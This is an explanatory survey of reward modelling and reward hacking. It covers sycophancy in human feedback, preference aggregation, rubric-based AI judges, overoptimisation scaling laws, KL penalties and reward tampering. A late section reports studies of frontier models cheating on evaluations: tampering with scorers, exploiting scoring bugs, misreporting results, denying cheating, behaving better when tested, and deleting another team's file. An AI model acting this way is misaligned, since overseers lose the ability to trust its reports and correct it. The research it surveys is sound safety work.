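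Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions in which the user was mistaken, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As N grew, picking the highest-scoring of N responses made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest. A learned reward can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions and increase it on others in the same training run.

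Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters' bias toward agreement is worse when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share any misconception it contains. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. The differences between the Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets fit the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Applying this penalty requires a detector for such agreement, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

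### One score for many people

Raters may see everything and judge it carefully but want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students about college. It can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families, or use the space for something else. Suppose 20 per cent of the students who give feedback have low incomes, and the two answers have these utilities:

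| | Low income (20%) | High income (80%) | Average utility | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Mention something else | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but the fitted reward puts the other answer ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The comparisons would be the same even if the grant were worth 1,000 to the poorer students, because each student says only which answer is better, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however much of it there is. The fitted reward does match that ranking when individual differences behave like random noise of the same kind for every option. A chatbot that knew each student's income could avoid the problem by giving richer and poorer students different answers.

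They also prove that, if raters compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70 per cent. The reward therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A. If C were left out of the comparisons, the reward would put A first.

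This gives raters a reason to lie. If the larger group pretends to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average falls to 40 per cent and A comes first.

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. One proposed alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each response a single score. It models the chance that one response beats another and looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Here that policy picks A, B and C equally often. This handles the cycle, but it doesn't help the poorer students, because the answer that 80 per cent prefer still wins.

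Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy still scores responses, but estimates a distribution of scores for each one, so that a wide spread indicates disagreement. They tested it in 2023 on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its estimated distribution reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This rule suits safety, where one strong objection should count. But it could also give the grant advice a low score if some students disliked it intensely, so a designer still has to decide whose objections matter.

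### Scores for responses that nobody compared

A reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything its raters saw. Suppose users' claims are correct in 95 per cent of the training comparisons, so that the better response usually agrees with the user. A model that has learned only "agreement is good" ranks those pairs correctly and misranks every pair in which the user's claim is false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model can learn this wrong lesson from data full of valid claims, even when agreement was rewarded for good reasons.

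Length is another such shortcut. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes in RLHF. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much steadier and the policy did better on a test of open-ended questions that corrects for style.

The shift gets worse during training, because the policy moves towards behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the agent's latest behaviour, and found that this improved results and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. A fixed reward model isn't corrected in this way, which is one reason long training can make the policy worse.

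Designers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a set of responses that people or automatic checks have marked as better or worse. Other models wrote those responses, but for training to succeed, the reward model must be accurate on the policy's own responses, and the rewards it gives them must vary enough.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores predict well how useful a reward model will be for best-of-N sampling, but that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. For RLHF, it recommends copying the top model's recipe instead of using the model itself. *R-Align* (2026) shows that judges with similar scores can lead to very different training results. Two language models scored similarly as judges on three benchmarks, and each then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on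 tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other collapsed.

Newer benchmarks predict policy performance somewhat better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by how well they predict individual users' preferences, and compared that ranking with how well policies performed using each model. The rank correlation was 0.37 for PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, and 0.26 for best-of-N, where 1 would mean the same order. Two comparable benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Correlations this low make benchmark rankings a poor guide to choosing a reward model, and a short trial run with the actual policy is probably better evidence.

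### AI judges and written rubrics

By 2026 many projects had stopped fitting a reward model to comparisons and instead asked a language model to mark each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, which used one fixed set of principles for every prompt. Newer rubrics are specific to the prompt and cover medicine, science and the humanities. In the simplest version,

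reward = points for the criteria that the judge considers met / total points available

A rubric has one clear advantage over a fitted reward model, which is that anyone can read it and see what earns points.

AI judges agree with people quite well on ordinary cases but less well on hard ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader for sycophancy matched the majority of three human labels on 275 of 299 responses, and matched five experts' agreed verdict on 92.9 per cent of 99 others. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The two judges agreed with each other on 93.6 per cent of runs, but on 25 runs from a sample chosen mostly for difficulty, each matched the human verdict only 19 times. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human on 18 runs out of 23, so a second AI opinion added little. Training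 pushes a policy towards hard cases, because the policy gains most from responses that the judge overrates.

A rubric can also give a worse response the higher score even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. Suppose a patient describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points each for five other things, such as explaining possible causes and asking about medication. A response that says only "call an ambulance now" gets 5 points out of 15. A response that does the five other things but suggests seeing a doctor next week gets 10.

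*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in trained models, whose rubric scores rose even though a judge that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model. The paper tested other explanations. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent did not make them more appropriate, and a judge from another model family ranked the models in the same order. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same rubric data, without reinforcement learning, improved the model. Changing only how the points were combined did affect the collapse in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science. In the chest-pain example, the designer could award the extra points only to responses that get the main decision right, so the dangerous response would score 0.

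That works only if the main decision appears in the rubric. Language models now write many rubrics, and *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that these rubrics may omit an essential criterion or describe it incompletely, so that a poor response earns full marks. The paper proposes an adversarial search for such loopholes while the rubric is being generated, before a policy finds them in training.

The wording of a rubric can also bring sycophancy back. Shapira and colleagues suggest that AI feedback based on explicit rules could avoid human raters' biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that would make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and the 20 included appealing values such as empathy and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with rubrics that emphasised these values or played them down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement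 by about 3 percentage points. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to favour sycophancy, and values drawn at random could raise or lower agreement.

The judge matters as much as the list. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true reward + bias + noise

where the bias might favour long answers, flattering ones or ones that vouch for their own correctness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the true reward. Averaging several judges reduces the noise, but it leaves any bias that they share.

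In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone substantially changed the results. A plain average of the judges did no better than the best single judge. The researchers beat every single judge when they gave more weight to confident judges and skipped responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. With this method, a mistake that all the judges make confidently would still end up in the reward.

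Rubrics can also go out of date during training, because a criterion that once separated good answers from bad ones is useless once every answer meets it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites methods that rewrite the criteria during training by comparing the policy's newer responses. It also cites a concern that when models grade themselves, their own scores may improve while a stronger judge's scores do not. Rewriting the rubric makes this harder to notice because early and late scores no longer measure the same thing. The designer therefore needs a separate, fixed test that is never used as the reward.

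## Proxy rewards under strong optimisation

The video game *CoastRunners* is a boat race, but its score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent trained on the score would learn to race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent's average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

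Random errors in the score would have averaged out, but the score was too high on every lap of the lagoon. The more thoroughly a learner searches for reward, the more likely it is to find a systematic error like this one.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Formally, there must be two policies π and π′ such that

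proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, and true return of π > true return of π′

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
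| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

These verdicts assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, the proxy in the first row becomes hackable too. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic nine times in ten and never cleans the bedroom. Its proxy return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. If it starts cleaning the attic every time but stops cleaning the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1.

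Skalse and colleagues prove that, when every stochastic policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return, in which case it provides no learning signal.

The proof uses the same formula for the return as Alice's linear programme, a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts (how often the policy takes each action in each state). A policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the proxy's direction is north and the true reward's is north-east. A small step west-north-west then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out such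 steps, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment, does not allow arbitrarily small changes from one policy to another. If at least two policies in such a set have different visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One way to find it is to change the true reward gradually towards a reward that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the pair about to switch is tied, so the reward at that point has lost a distinction but has not reversed any. This result offers little reassurance about language models, which choose their words at random and whose probabilities training adjusts by small amounts.

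Under this very strict definition, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no learner would find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause reward hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

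### Better or worse than not training

A designer whose proxy is hackable still has to decide whether to train on it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the trained policy with a reference policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning or a simulation of ordinary human driving. It requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The paper calls such a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

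Suppose the reference policy for the cleaning robot cleans each room with probability one half, which gives an average true return of 1.5. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Any policy that maximises this proxy cleans both rooms, for a true return of at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense. A proxy that counts only the attic has a correlation of 0.58, and a robot can maximise it by cleaning the attic and nothing else. This proxy is hackable because the true return then falls to 1, below the reference policy's 1.5.

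One experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward was minus the total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. But the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved fast while the cars stuck behind the autonomous ones waited indefinitely.

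The newer reference-policy definition answers the practical question better because it compares training with something the designer could do instead. The stricter definition mainly shows that a designer can almost never stop checking the results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that the reference-policy definition can support a guarantee by proving that the best policy for its repaired proxy is no worse than the reference.

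The newer definition is easy to satisfy, since a policy that barely beats the reference passes, however much better it could have been. Finding the correlation also requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The definition considers only policies that fully maximise the proxy, but training usually stops well short of that, so a hackable proxy may be useful for a while.

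### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a proxy stays useful. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much to use throughout training. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the proxy score climbed.

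Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much the policy gains at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

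Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to its starting level when d is 4. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the score peaks at about 150 sampled responses and the gain disappears at about 24 million. Few people would sample that many, but in reinforcement learning the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run can pass the peak just by continuing.

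Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy.

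Simple random noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose each response's proxy score is its true score plus independent noise, and the true scores and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. A response that scores 4 above average on the proxy then has a true score 2 above average, on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a higher true score. The proxies' errors must therefore have had some other pattern.

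Later work extends and partly revises these curves. Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. Correcting for response length did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

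The original study could not find an equally neat rule for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes one:

performance ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K), approximately

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The paper proves that this is an upper limit and that a policy can reach it, up to constant factors. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It has a ceiling where the earlier formulas have a peak. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more optimisation brings no benefit, and more data raises the ceiling very slowly. Doubling it means quadrupling ln M, which would take a designer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

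Both projects used a reward model to stand in for the true reward, so they measure one neural network's errors against another network's scores. Errors that the gold model shares do not appear in the curves, even if people would notice them. The curves may also be unusually smooth. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A designer who extrapolated from the early part of such a run would expect the true reward to keep rising.

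### Low error can hide a large loss

A reward model that is almost always right on its training data can still lead to a very poor policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure how poor a policy is by its regret, the true return of the best possible policy minus that of the trained one. For any fixed level of average error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

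Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot, and one response in 10,000 in its data promises a refund that the company will not pay. Honest responses have a true reward of 1, and false promises have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every honest response correctly but gives false promises 2 instead of 0, so its average error is 0.0002. The policy that maximises its score makes a false promise every time, so the true return is 0 and the regret is 1, the largest possible. If false promises were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 1.

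The average error weights each response by how often it occurs in the data, whereas the regret depends on the responses the trained policy chooses. Optimisation shifts the weight towards responses the reward model overrates. Testing the reward model on fresh data from the same source would not reveal the problem, because false promises would be just as rare there.

A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible response. If each response makes up at least a share q of the data and the average error is ε, the model's error on any one response is at most ε/q, so the regret is at most 2ε/q. With 1,000 equally common responses, an average error of 0.00005 keeps the regret to at most 0.1. The guarantee is useless for a chatbot, because there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

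### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty makes it costly for the policy to turn rare responses into common ones. Let β now be the coefficient of the penalty. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a flawed response has an original probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 5 points above everything else. With β at 1, the multiplier is 148 and the flawed response stays very rare. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the policy gives the flawed response more than 99 per cent of the time. A KL penalty therefore works when flawed responses are rare enough relative to how much the reward model overrates them. A strict penalty also limits improvement, because it holds back rare excellent responses as much as rare flawed ones.

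Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence from the initial policy, but it did not raise the gold score at that divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even a very strict KL penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. Extreme errors are then rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to stop the policy from using them.

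Suppose one response in t² from the initial model has an error larger than t. A policy could copy the initial model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives one of these responses. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table compares the KL divergence of this policy with that of a similar policy when the errors are light-tailed and exceed t with probability e^(−t):

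| Size of the error, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 response in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 response in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors in the proxy reward have a heavy-tailed distribution, the policy can get the same gain with almost no penalty by exploiting larger errors less often. Its other responses are the same as the initial model's, so users see no improvement even though the proxy reward has risen sharply. Kwa and colleagues name this failure after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

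Weakening the penalty provably raises the true reward without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit.

Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that some language reward models have light tails. They used two open reward models to score random text and text from a Llama chat model, and most of the score distributions looked like bell curves. They then searched for token strings that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. A policy that used the best string 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward for a KL divergence of more than 13. The reassuring theorem also assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice, so it does not cover ordinary RLHF even when the tails are light. The bad policies they describe are only one family of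 high-scoring policies, and a real training run may never find them.

A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, which is one advantage of a pass-or-fail verifier, but bounds do not prevent ordinary reward hacking. If a program that fools the tests earns 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.05, the multiplier is again about 485 million.

### A stricter penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual penalty. The first replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely, the KL divergence counts each use of that response as ln 1,000, or about 7, while the χ² divergence counts it as 999.

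The second change is to compare the situations two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the small reductions added up and took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, comparing situations as well as actions is the same as comparing actions alone.

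With these changes, they prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and each gain is the improvement over that policy, in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.5. If χ² is 0.36, the true gain is at least 0.175. If χ² is 1, the lower bound on the true gain is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

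The table gives true returns from their experiments, where higher is better:

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
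| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in all four settings. The usual KL penalty prevented the disaster but gave almost no improvement over the reference policy in pandemic control and none in glucose control. The new penalty helped most in glucose control and had only a small advantage in RLHF. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A designer can get a suggested strength from the theorem, but must first estimate the correlation.

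The "true" reward in the RLHF column was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too, so they did not train on it, which explains the column's last cell.

### Eight checks for a written reward

Designers can find many faults in a hand-written reward before any training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose eight checks:

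| Check | The fault to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Bonuses for partial progress that can change the best policy |
| Preference order | A pair of journeys that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other |
| Risk tolerance | A willingness to accept more crashes than people would |
| Learnable loopholes | A way to score well by doing something nobody wants |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn no reward, such as passengers' comfort |
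| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjustments made after watching a particular agent train |
| Incomplete description | A published reward without details such as the discount or the rule for ending an attempt |

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a driverless car earns 1 for every metre of a one-kilometre trip, loses 100 for a crash, and earns nothing if it stays parked. A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400. This is higher than the score for staying parked, so the reward fails the check on preference order.

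Raising the penalty to 10,000 corrects the order, because the crash now scores −9,500. But a completed trip still scores 1,000, so setting out has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below 1,000/10,500, or about 9.5 per cent. A designer might miss this because a penalty of 10,000 seems severe, but lowering the break-even point to one crash in a million trips would take a penalty of about a billion.

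An earlier version of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveys 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one that Knox and colleagues could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They report "near-universal flaws" in the rewards. This is strong evidence that experts routinely publish faulty rewards, but it does not show that any particular agent exploited a fault.

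The check for loopholes is the hardest because the designer must anticipate what a learner will find. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this check as impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving, and reports finding no comprehensive automatic alternative. It suggests starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. The checks also suit written rewards better than learned ones, because a designer can use a reward model to rank two journeys but cannot read its terms to see what is missing.

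### How often current models cheat

By 2025, reward hacking had become common in language models that work on long tasks with tools. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

Several evaluators now publish cheating rates. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests agents on 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. The figures below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from a news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

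| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

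Cheating rates depend heavily on the scenarios tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on HoneyBench, a test still in development, and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. The two models tie in Gray Swan's test. Neither result is an estimate of how often the models cheat in everyday work.

Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. When peralice added a line to one HoneyBench scenario saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, but it means that a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may be partly a response to the test.

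Some cheating escapes detection. peralice at first thought HoneyBench's graders were wrongly accusing Fable 5.2, because its explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Asking the model whether it cheated is no more reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

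*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) considers both AI judges and human inspection potentially unreliable, so it plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. The two positions are compatible because they disagree about unclear cases. Planted loopholes give a dependable count of how often agents use them, but they don't reveal shortcuts that the evaluator didn't plant.

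Most of these tests also involve only one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. A model's cheating rate when working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how often a team of its copies will cheat.

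The tests measure what a finished model does, not whether the reward would remain reliable if training continued. Further training can reinforce even rare cheating. If a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of attempts, about 6 per cent of groups of eight attempts will contain a cheat. On a task the model cannot yet do honestly, the cheat may be the only attempt that earns a reward, and the update will then make cheating more likely.

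## Keeping the reward outside the agent's influence

The *CoastRunners* boat earned all its points under the rules of the game. The scoring program worked as written, but it counted the wrong things. An agent that could reach the computer's memory might have done even better by overwriting the score. That would be reward tampering, which means gaining reward by changing the process that produces it.

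The reward is f(O(w)), a rule f applied to an observation O of the outcome w. Suppose the charging robot earns 1 whenever its position sensor places it at the dock. It could earn an undeserved reward in several ways:

| What the robot does | What it changes | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parks at a dock that someone has unplugged | Only the outcome | Exploiting a flaw |
| Holds a magnet to the sensor so that it reads "dock" | The observation, O | Input tampering |
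| Edits the program so that it always outputs 1 | The rule, f | Reward function tampering |
| Misleads the people whose judgements train the rule | The data behind f | Feedback tampering |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares tampering with the reward rule to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner stimulated the pleasure centres of rats' brains with electrodes. A designer can correct a flaw in the rule by writing a better one, but this doesn't help if the agent can replace it.

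### When the observed reward may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state a true reward and an observed one:

observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

The corruption function C can differ from state to state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns any true reward there into 1, the highest possible reading. Elsewhere, C leaves the reward unchanged. The model covers both flawed rewards and tampering, because in both cases the learner sees a reward that is too high.

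Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0.6 for baking cakes. The sensor may be working, or it may be reversed, so that it shows 1 minus the true reward:

| | True reward if the sensor works | True reward if the sensor is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The robot sees the same numbers whether the sensor works or is reversed, so it cannot adapt its behaviour to the true case. Always showering loses 0.4 a step if the sensor is reversed, and always baking loses 0.4 a step if it works. Choosing between them by coin toss loses an average of 0.2 a step in either case, and no policy has a better worst case. Everitt and colleagues use this kind of reversal to prove that, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

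Learners can fail under much milder conditions than reversed sensors. Suppose that at most two of 100 states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that maximises the observed reward can still lose 0.99 a step, out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can lose as much, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt and settles on the state that looks best, even if it is one of them.

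### Learning about a state from somewhere else

An ordinary learner finds out a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt reading there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can also get information about each state from other states. For instance, a robot whose reward sensor malfunctions in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. If information might be corrupt in at most q states, this works if the agent gets information about each state either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. When q is 1, three states are enough, because at most one can be wrong and the other two will agree.

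Some sources of information meet this condition more easily than others. A robot that infers the reward from its owner's actions learns mostly about nearby states. Stories can describe any state, and the robot can hear them almost anywhere. Careful human evaluation can take place in a laboratory that the designers have made safe.

The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the robot is rather than what it is asking about. If its owner has a mistaken view of showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. An agent that could tamper with the channel carrying all the answers could also corrupt more places than the designer allowed for.

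An agent with no other source of information about the true reward can limit the damage by acting as a quantiliser, which picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of about 0.97, about 316 states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3 per cent and the average true reward is at least about 0.94. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies is less safe, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

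### Steering a reward that is still being learned

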